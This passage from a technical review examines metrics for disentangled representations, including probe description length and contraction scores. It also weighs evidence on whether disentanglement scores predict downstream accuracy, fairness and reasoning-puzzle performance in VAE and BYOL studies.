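On layer 0, which represents each word without its sentence, accuracy is higher for the random tags. This makes sense because a random tag depends only on the word, while the real tag can depend on the context. But the message is 75% longer for the random tags, since a probe has to learn an arbitrary tag for each word and no general rule can shorten the list. The variational code also kept more units for the random tags on this layer, with 214 and 137 in the two hidden layers, compared with 33 and 49 for the real tags.

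The description length was also steadier than accuracy. In eight of ten probe settings, accuracy on layer 0 was higher for the random tags, but the description length was always shorter for the real ones. Changing the random seed alone could reverse which of layers 1 and 2 had the higher accuracy, but not which had the shorter description length.

This stability does not hold when the amount of data changes. Whitney and colleagues used the same kind of probe on ELMo with datasets of different sizes. Layer 0 had the shortest description with 461 examples but the longest with 474,838, at 92,403 nats against 52,649 for layer 1. If a code leaves any uncertainty about the factor, the description also keeps growing as examples are added, so two lengths are comparable only for the same dataset. Voita and Titov's method is well suited to comparing codes on a fixed benchmark such as MPI3D, but less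 suited to measuring how readable a code is in general.

A long description length also does not show whether the code lacks information or the probe needed many examples to find it, a distinction that DCI-ES makes. Comparing the online length with the loss of a probe trained on all the data helps to tell these cases apart, and Voita and Titov interpret the difference as the number of bits needed to describe the model.

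### Retraction and contraction

Zhang and Sugiyama approach informativeness through the map m from factor values to codes. Mathematicians call a function h that recovers the factors from the codes a retraction of m, so the retraction score measures how close the best available h comes:

min over h of the average of d(h(m(z)), z),

where d is a distance. The average can also be a maximum or a mean square. This is a probe error in more general notation, and it requires the same decisions about which functions h to allow and how to fit them. Zhang and Sugiyama used linear functions.

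The contraction score needs no h. It compares every pair of factor settings z and z′ with their codes and averages

max(0, d(z, z′) − d(m(z), m(z′))).

The result is zero only if every pair of codes is at least as far apart as the factor settings they represent, so no two settings share a code when it is zero. Computing it requires a distance measure for factor values and another for codes, but no training. Gradient methods can optimise it, so it can also serve as a training objective.

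Both scores were below 1 on the nonlinear code mentioned earlier, which stores the squares of three factors that each range from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The linear retraction scored below 1 because a line only approximates a square root, with an R² of 0.93 for each factor.

The contraction score is below 1 for a different reason. The settings (0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) are 0.87 apart, but their codes, (0, 0, 0) and (0.25, 0.25, 0.25), are only 0.43 apart. This is the worst pair, with a shortfall of 0.43, which Zhang and Sugiyama's conversion e⁻ˣ turns into the published score of 0.65. Multiplying the code by ten would leave its information unchanged but raise the score to 1, because even the closest values, 0 and 0.1, would then have codes 0.1 apart.

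Shrinking a code has the opposite effect. The code that only multiplied the factors by 0.01 got the same worst-pair score as a constant code, which contains no information about them. Boosted trees, whose splits don't depend on scale, gave the shrunken code an informativeness of 1.00 and the constant code 0.00. Rescaling every dimension to the same spread before scoring would fix this, but it would also magnify dimensions that contain nothing but slight noise.

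The contraction score, averaged over pairs, can be high even when a code contains no information about the factors. A random code averaged 0.83, while a nonlinear mixture from which boosted trees predicted the factors perfectly averaged 0.78. Two points in a random code are usually far enough apart to satisfy the formula, even though their positions are unrelated to the factors.

The choice of distance between factor values can affect the score as much as the code does. When an angle is stored as a point on a circle, angles just above −180° and just below 180° have almost the same code. If d is the difference between the two numbers, the shortfall is nearly 2π and the worst-pair score is 0.002. If d is the distance around the circle, the worst shortfall is π − 2 and the score is 0.32. For categorical factors such as object shape, the only natural distance is whether two values are equal.

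Zhang and Sugiyama also scored four kinds of VAE on four image datasets. The average contraction score ranked the models much as the linear retraction did, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for the mean squared error. The contraction score's correlation with informativeness from boosted trees was −0.42. Each ranking contained only four models, so these correlations are imprecise, and Zhang and Sugiyama suggest that the disagreement may come from the different predictors. Computing contraction on MPI3D took about two seconds, while the DCI scores took about five minutes. This makes contraction practical during training, where a researcher can control the scale of the code, but a trained probe is still the safer way to compare codes from different encoders.

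## Whether the link between disentanglement scores and downstream performance is an artefact

Disentanglement scores may be linked to downstream performance because several of them partly measure how much information a code contains, and because decision trees do better on codes that give each factor its own dimension. These explanations have more support than the use of linear models, which cannot account for most of the link. The link also appears with scores that fit no linear model, and it is generally stronger when the downstream model consists of decision trees.

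### The experiment behind the doubt

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) first reported the link in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, after training more than 12,000 models on seven datasets. The 2020 study added an eighth, MPI3D. It used 1,800 models per dataset, or 14,400 in all, covering every combination of six kinds of VAE, six strengths of the penalty meant to encourage disentanglement, and 50 random seeds.

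The downstream task was to predict the factors themselves. Locatello and colleagues used each encoder to encode 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 labelled images, trained a separate classifier for each factor on the resulting codes, and averaged the accuracies on new images. They did this once with logistic regression, choosing its penalty by cross-validation, and once with boosted trees at their default settings. For each dataset, they calculated the rank correlation between each disentanglement score and accuracy. A rank correlation is 1 when two measures rank the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

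On dSprites and its variants, which add colour, noise or a patch of a painting to the same simple shapes, every score except modularity rose with accuracy. The pattern was weaker on Shapes3D, and weaker still or absent on other datasets such as Cars3D. In the doctoral thesis *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*, which includes the same experiment, Locatello (2021) suggests that Cars3D may be harder because one of its factors, the type of car, has 183 values, many more than the others.

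Advocates of disentanglement argued that, besides improving accuracy, a disentangled code should let a model learn from fewer labelled examples. To test this, Locatello and colleagues divided each code's accuracy with 100 examples by its accuracy with 10,000 and called the result statistical efficiency. Codes with higher disentanglement scores were not reliably more efficient. The main exception was Shapes3D, where codes with higher DCI disentanglement or MIG were more efficient with boosted trees.

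The ratio is a poor measure of how quickly a classifier learns. Suppose a classifier reaches 30% accuracy on code A with 100 examples and 33% with 10,000, while on code B it reaches 60% and 90%. Code B gives far higher accuracy at both sizes, but its efficiency is 0.67 and code A's is 0.91. In the study, some AnnealedVAE models likewise looked highly efficient on the dSprites variant with painted backgrounds because their accuracy was low even with 10,000 examples. The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence against the claim about sample efficiency.

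### Four explanations for the correlation

In 2019, Locatello and colleagues wrote that they could not tell whether disentangled codes really perform better or whether some scores partly capture informativeness. In the 2020 version, they added the suspicion about linear models. More generally, the score and the task may favour the same kind of predictor. The correlation may also depend on which encoders the researchers chose to train.

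| Explanation | Why scores and performance would rise together | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Separation helps | A model learns more easily when each factor has its own dimension | No correlation among codes from which the factors are equally easy to predict |
| Scores measure informativeness | A code that loses a factor gets a lower score and also predicts that factor worse | A correlation that remains among equally informative codes |
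| Shared predictor | The score and the task both favour codes that suit one kind of model | A correlation that remains when only one of the two models changes |
| Pool of models | The training settings change separation and information together | The same correlation in very different encoders |

More than one of these can be true, and for some scores the overlap with informativeness follows from the formula. No single dimension can hold more information than the whole code c, so the gap that MIG measures for a factor z satisfies

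gap / H(z) ≤ I(c; z) / H(z).

MIG therefore cannot exceed the average share of the factors' information that the code contains. Suppose there are five independent factors, each with ten equally likely values, and three codes store five, four and three of them, with each stored factor in its own dimension. The codes' MIG scores are 1, 0.8 and 0.6. A classifier that reads the stored factors and guesses the missing ones has an average accuracy of 1, 0.82 and 0.64. Both measures rank the codes in the same order, even though all three codes separate their stored factors equally well.

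The FactorVAE score has a similar overlap. When its procedure fixes a factor that the code lacks, no dimension varies less than usual, so the majority-vote classifier has no information with which to identify the factor.

The choice of task increases the overlap further, because researchers measure informativeness by predicting the factors from the code. The study's "downstream performance" is therefore an informativeness score, with logistic regression or boosted trees as the probe. The connection is closer for DCI disentanglement, which the library computes by fitting boosted trees with default settings to 10,000 labelled codes. The largest downstream task that uses trees does the same, so the same trained trees could supply both the importances for the score and the accuracy for the task.

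The two measures could also be correlated because the models in the pool were trained with different settings. On average, the kind of VAE and the strength of its penalty together explained 59% of the variance in the disentanglement scores, and the rest came from the random seed. In a β-VAE, the penalty also limits how much information about the image the code can carry. Changing the penalty can therefore change both the disentanglement score and accuracy, even if disentanglement itself has no effect on accuracy.

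### Testing the suspicion about linear models

If linear models caused the correlation, it should appear mainly for SAP and the BetaVAE score. But on the dSprites datasets, it also appeared for DCI disentanglement, FactorVAE and MIG, none of which used a linear model in the 2020 study. Modularity was the only exception, and it doesn't use a linear model either, so this exception cannot explain why the other scores correlated with downstream performance.

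The downstream results are also evidence against the link being an artefact of linear models. According to Locatello's thesis, disentanglement scores generally correlated better with the accuracy of boosted trees than with that of logistic regression, whereas such an artefact should have produced the opposite pattern.

The sentence that raises the doubt cites the original papers on DCI and SAP, not the study's own versions of these scores. The doubt may be reasonable for the original metrics, but it does not fit the scores the study computed. Linear models may still have strengthened the correlation for SAP or BetaVAE. Testing this would require computing each score with linear and nonlinear predictors and correlating both versions with the same downstream results.

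### The axis bias of decision trees

Disentanglement scores, especially DCI disentanglement, correlate more strongly with downstream performance when the downstream model is boosted trees. Locatello attributes this to the trees' "stronger axis bias". Trees split on one dimension at a time, so they can lose accuracy when several dimensions share a factor.

The loss grows steadily with the amount of mixing. In the earlier example, a single split predicts whether one of two rotated Gaussian factors is positive. For a rotation of φ radians, up to 45 degrees, the best split is right with probability 1 − φ/π. This gives 94% accuracy at 10 degrees and 75% at 45 degrees, but logistic regression can reach 100% at every angle.

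A score and a task can share this bias even when they use different models. MIG uses no trees, but it also uses one dimension at a time, so a rotation lowers both MIG and the accuracy of a shallow tree. The correlation is not an artefact for someone who plans to use trees, because they benefit from the separated code. But it is misleading as evidence that separated codes will also help a neural network or a linear model.

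The best evidence on this comes from Eastwood and colleagues, who changed the model while keeping the codes and tasks the same. They produced 30 codes by training plain autoencoders, VAEs and β-VAEs on MPI3D, with 10 or 50 code dimensions and five random seeds each. Seven of the 14 tasks they made up were to predict a weighted sum of all the factors, with random weights between 0 and 1. The other seven were to tell whether one factor was above its median.

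They ran the comparison twice. In one version, they computed the scores with neural networks and solved the tasks with linear models. In the other, they used random forests for both, limiting the trees to a depth of ten splits for the tasks. The table shows how each score correlates with average performance over all 14 tasks.

| Models | Disentanglement (D) | Informativeness (I) | Explicitness (E) |
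|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks for scores, linear models for tasks | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| Random forests for both | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.88 |

With linear task models, disentanglement was almost unrelated to performance, as the invariance of linear probes would suggest. With forests, the correlation was strong. Its rank correlation with performance was slightly higher than that of explicitness (0.81 against 0.78), though 30 codes are too few to distinguish such similar values.

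The correlation nearly vanished when the downstream model was linear, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that linear models create it. The result supports the broader idea of a shared bias, but Eastwood and colleagues changed the predictor behind the score and the downstream model at the same time. Pairing the forest-based D with a linear downstream model, and the network-based D with a forest, would show which change mattered.

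### How much of explicitness's correlation is built in

Explicitness measures how little probe capacity it takes to reach the best prediction, so it was almost certain to correlate with downstream performance on the tasks with linear models. The correlations of 0.96 and 0.88 are therefore weak evidence that explicitness is the most useful score to report.

Take a task whose target is a weighted sum of the factors, y = Σ Mₖzₖ. If ẑₖ is the best linear prediction of factor zₖ from the code, then the best linear prediction of y is Σ Mₖẑₖ. The error on the task is

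y − ŷ = Σ Mₖ(zₖ − ẑₖ).

The linear probe's errors on the factors determine the downstream result, so the task adds no new information. If the errors on different factors are uncorrelated, the mean squared error on the task is the sum of the factors' mean squared errors, each multiplied by Mₖ², where Mₖ is the task's weight on factor k. With random weights between 0 and 1, Mₖ² averages 1/3, so the expected task error is a third of the sum of the factor errors.

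The linear probe's loss is also the first point on the curve used to calculate explicitness. When all the codes reach similar losses with large probes, most of the differences in explicitness come from the low-capacity end of the curve. Correlating explicitness with performance on these tasks is then close to correlating the linear probe's loss with itself. The threshold tasks test slightly more because they require classification, but each still depends on only one factor. With linear models, the correlation was 0.96 for both types of task.

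The 30 codes also provide less evidence than 30 independent codes would, because they came from only six combinations of encoder and code size, and the five seeds of each combination probably produced similar codes. Half the codes had 50 dimensions, and larger codes tend to have higher explicitness and to suit linear models better. Code size could therefore account for part of the correlation. A stronger test would use codes of one size and tasks that depend on interactions between factors, such as whether two objects have the same colour.

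Even so, the results support the modest recommendation that anyone planning to train a low-capacity model on a code should measure how well a low-capacity probe does on it. Explicitness includes that measurement, but informativeness from the best available probe does not, which explains why informativeness had weaker correlations with downstream performance here (0.47 and 0.40).

### Fairness among equally accurate codes

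Researchers can separate the effect of disentanglement from that of informativeness by comparing codes that are equally informative. Locatello, Abbati and colleagues (2019) did this in *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations*, for a task where the arrangement of information might matter more than its amount.

The researchers used boosted trees to predict one factor, the target, from the codes of 12,600 of the trained models. Another factor stood in for a sensitive attribute, such as a person's sex. The trees never received the sensitive factor as a label, and the two factors were independent, so a fair classifier should make the same mix of predictions for every value of the sensitive factor. Suppose a classifier labels 60% of red objects, 40% of blue objects and 50% of all objects as large. Each colour's rate differs from the overall rate by 0.10, so the unfairness is 0.10. For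 targets with more than two values, the researchers used the total variation distance, which extends this calculation. They averaged the unfairness over all pairs of target and sensitive factors.

Every disentanglement score except modularity consistently correlated with lower unfairness, and DCI disentanglement had the strongest correlation. But more accurate classifiers were also fairer, partly because the error rate limits how unfair a classifier can be. The target is independent of the sensitive factor, so a classifier that makes no errors is perfectly fair. If all sensitive values are equally common, the average unfairness cannot exceed twice the error rate, so an error rate of 5% limits it to 0.10.

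To correct for accuracy, the researchers took each code's disentanglement score and subtracted the average score of the five codes closest to it in tree accuracy. They adjusted unfairness the same way. For example, a code with a disentanglement score of 0.6 whose five neighbours average 0.5 gets an adjusted score of 0.1. The adjusted scores still correlated with adjusted fairness on most datasets, although less strongly than before the adjustment. The exceptions were BetaVAE and FactorVAE on Shapes3D; MIG, DCI disentanglement and SAP on SmallNORB (photographs of toys); and modularity in general.

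These results are the best evidence in this group of studies that separation has some benefit of its own. The correction may remove part of that benefit, because trees are more accurate on separated codes, so holding their accuracy constant also holds some of the separation constant. But two codes with the same average accuracy can retain different factors, and that difference could also affect fairness. The predictions and the DCI scores also both came from trees, so the correction does not rule out a shared bias toward axis-aligned codes.

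Nai, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Disentanglement in Downstream Tasks*, repeated the fairness test on Shapes3D with logistic regression instead of trees. They used the same six kinds of VAE, as well as BYOL encoders, whose training doesn't specifically encourage disentanglement. Negative correlations in the table mean that codes with higher scores gave fairer predictions.

| Score | Correlation with unfairness, VAEs | Correlation with unfairness, BYOL |
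|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression accuracy | −0.96 | −0.97 |
| Linear regression (negative error) | −0.86 | −0.84 |
| BetaVAE | −0.64 | −0.12 |
| FactorVAE | −0.60 | 0.28 |
| SAP | −0.32 | 0.52 |
| DCI disentanglement (boosted trees) | −0.26 | Not computed |
| MIG | −0.03 | 0.40 |

DCI disentanglement was the best disentanglement score for predicting fairness when the downstream models were trees. With logistic regression, it was a much worse predictor than the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores. The two studies used different sets of trained models, so the comparison is rough, but an axis bias shared by DCI and the trees would produce this kind of change.

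Changing the encoder had an equally large effect. Among the BYOL codes, higher SAP and MIG scores were associated with less fair predictions. Locatello and colleagues had warned in the original fairness study that the relationship might differ for another set of methods.

The values of −0.96 and −0.97 should be read with the same caution as those for explicitness. The researchers used logistic regression both to compute the informativeness score and to make the predictions whose fairness they measured, and higher accuracy itself limits how unfair predictions can be. Informativeness therefore ranks first in this table partly because both measurements rely on the same predictor.

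### Reasoning puzzles

Some tasks require a model to do more than read out the factors. *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues, 2019) used puzzles modelled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a human intelligence test. Eight images fill all but the last space of a three-by-three grid, and the model chooses the missing image from six candidates. Some factors, such as wall colour and object shape, stay constant within each row. These are the same factors in every row, but their values differ between rows. The model must work out from the complete rows which factors these are, then choose the image that keeps them constant in the last row.

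The researchers trained 3,600 reasoning models on codes from 360 encoders. Models given disentangled codes performed better and, in particular, needed fewer examples to learn. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) repeated the experiment on Shapes3D with encoders trained on pairs of related images. Reasoning models that had seen few puzzles did better on codes from encoders with a lower reconstruction loss, but this advantage disappeared with more puzzles. A low reconstruction loss also suggests that a code retains much of the image, so the result doesn't show whether the advantage came from separating the factors or from retaining more information about them.

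Nai and colleagues tested the two explanations against each other. They trained 360 disentangling VAEs and 360 BYOL encoders, divided between Shapes3D and a version of dSprites adapted for the puzzles. They then trained ten reasoning models on each code: five WReNs, which compare panels in pairs, and five transformers. The table shows the best average accuracy for each combination. Guessing would give 17%. The numbers in brackets are disentanglement scores, calculated by applying the DCI formula to mutual information.

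| Dataset | Encoders | WReN | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | VAEs | 84.8% (0.60) | 87.0% (0.68) |
| Shapes3D | BYOL | 87.1% (0.13) | 88.0% (0.12) |
| Abstract dSprites | VAEs | 68.7% (0.29) | 66.4% (0.29) |
| Abstract dSprites | BYOL | 72.2% (0.13) | 78.1% (0.13) |

The best BYOL codes did at least as well as the best VAE codes, despite much lower disentanglement. On Shapes3D, learning from them was also about as fast. A code therefore doesn't need to separate the factors into different dimensions to do well on the puzzles. Separation may still help, because BYOL differs from a VAE in many other ways that could account for its performance, including code size. The BYOL codes had between 32 and 256 dimensions, whereas the VAE library used in the study gives codes ten dimensions.

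On Shapes3D, logistic regression accuracy correlated more strongly with puzzle performance than any disentanglement score did, at every stage of training examined. Among VAEs, the FactorVAE score and DCI disentanglement also had strong positive correlations with puzzle performance, but among BYOL encoders, the correlations for disentanglement scores were weak or negative.

Separation probably mattered so little because both types of reasoning model begin by taking weighted sums of the code dimensions, so they can learn to undo a linear mixture in their first layer. This learning may take some examples, which would fit with separated codes having an advantage only early in training.

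Nai and colleagues then adjusted the VAEs' disentanglement scores as the fairness study did, but used the five codes with the closest logistic regression accuracy. The adjusted scores correlated only mildly with puzzle performance. The researchers conclude that separation helps slightly during roughly the first 2,000 training steps, or 64,000 puzzles, and that informativeness explains most of the advantage reported earlier.

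Their adjustment probably makes the benefit look smaller than it is. As they describe it, they adjusted the disentanglement scores but not the puzzle accuracies, whereas the fairness study adjusted both. The accuracies therefore still varied with informativeness, which weakens any correlation with the adjusted scores. For ordinary linear correlations, adjusting only one side gives the fully adjusted correlation multiplied by √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between informativeness and performance. If r is 0.9, a fully adjusted correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.22. Adjusting both sides would give a fairer estimate of how much separation adds.

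### Which informativeness predicts performance

The two reasoning studies disagree partly because they used different probes. According to Nai and colleagues, van Steenkiste and colleagues measured informativeness with one-versus-rest logistic regression, the kind of probe that failed on the middle of three shapes in the earlier example. Multinomial logistic regression was more accurate on the same VAE codes, and its accuracy correlated more strongly with puzzle performance. The weaker linear probe therefore made informativeness look less important, and disentanglement more important by comparison.

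A neural network probe was the most accurate of the three, but its accuracy correlated weakly with puzzle performance. Nai and colleagues explain that it did so well on nearly all the codes that its scores were too similar to distinguish them. They take this as a reason to prefer multinomial logistic regression.

The choice of probe is somewhat circular, because the probe was selected partly for its correlation with the downstream results, and the study then reports that informativeness correlates best with those results. The neural network's failure also limits what the study can conclude. If nearly all the codes contain the factors, differences in the amount of information cannot explain why some codes perform much better than others. In that case, logistic regression mostly measures how easily a linear model can read the factors. The conclusion that informativeness matters more than disentanglement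 is therefore better stated as one about linear informativeness.

In these puzzles, a poorly chosen linear probe led researchers to underestimate a competing explanation for performance, and a better linear probe corrected the error. Contrary to part of the original suspicion, linear probes did not create a false link between disentanglement and performance.

Eastwood and colleagues note that Träuble and colleagues (2022) also found only a weak correlation between disentanglement and performance when neural networks learned to act by trial and reward (reinforcement learning). Nai and colleagues say those experiments, which included transfer from simulation to real robots, closely match their own findings, although all the encoders used were VAEs.

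*Measuring Orthogonality in Representations of Generative Models* (2024) introduces importance-weighted orthogonality, a score that measures whether different factors occupy directions at right angles to each other. This is a weaker requirement than giving each factor its own dimension, because the directions need not line up with the code dimensions. The score correlated more strongly with performance on common downstream tasks than the usual disentanglement scores did. Rotating the code preserves right angles but can change alignment with single dimensions, so this result is what one would expect if that alignment matters little to most downstream models.

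### When separation helps a linear model

Encoding factors in separate dimensions doesn't help an unpenalised linear model, but it may help a lot if the model can use only a few dimensions. *Synergies Between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle et al., 2023) studied tasks that depend on only a few factors. It found that disentangled codes improved performance on new data when the task model was sparse, meaning that most of its weights were zero.

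A calculation shows where the benefit comes from. Suppose a code has L independent Gaussian dimensions, the target is a weighted sum of them plus noise with variance σ², and the researcher fits an unpenalised regression without a constant to N examples. Estimating the weights adds an average of

σ² L / (N − L − 1)

to the squared error on new data. With 50 dimensions and 100 examples, the added error is 1.02σ², slightly more than the noise itself. If the target depends on two factors and each has its own dimension, a model that used only those two dimensions would have an added error of just 0.02σ².

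A lasso model can approach the lower figure only if it selects the two relevant dimensions. It generally cannot approach that figure on a mixed code, because the same target needs weight on many or all of the 50 dimensions. An unpenalised model has the same added error of 1.02σ² on both codes.

Conversely, Lachapelle and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, an encoder trained on many tasks must learn a disentangled code if the task models are as sparse as possible. Requiring linear predictors to be sparse can therefore favour disentangled codes, whereas using ordinary linear predictors favours neither disentangled nor entangled ones.

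The difference may help explain the 2020 results on statistical efficiency. Each task was to predict a single factor, so a separated code would have allowed very sparse solutions. Boosted trees can exploit this because every split uses one dimension. The study's logistic regression used its software's default penalty, on squared weights, which doesn't favour sparse solutions. This would fit the finding that disentanglement was associated with greater efficiency on Shapes3D for trees in particular.

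But the possible gain was small, because the codes had only ten dimensions. In the regression example, using one dimension instead of ten reduces the added error from 0.11σ² to 0.01σ² with 100 training examples. The benefit would be easier to detect with larger codes and fewer examples. The weighted-sum tasks of Eastwood and colleagues could not have shown it, since their targets depended on every factor.

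A researcher could avoid most of the problems with correlations across trained models by taking one code that separates the factors well, rotating it by increasing angles, and training the same downstream models on each version. The rotation would leave the information and the best linear prediction unchanged, so any loss of performance would come from the loss of separation. Comparing ridge regression, the lasso, boosted trees and a neural network would show which models benefit from separate dimensions, and varying the number of training examples would show whether the benefit persists as the training set grows.
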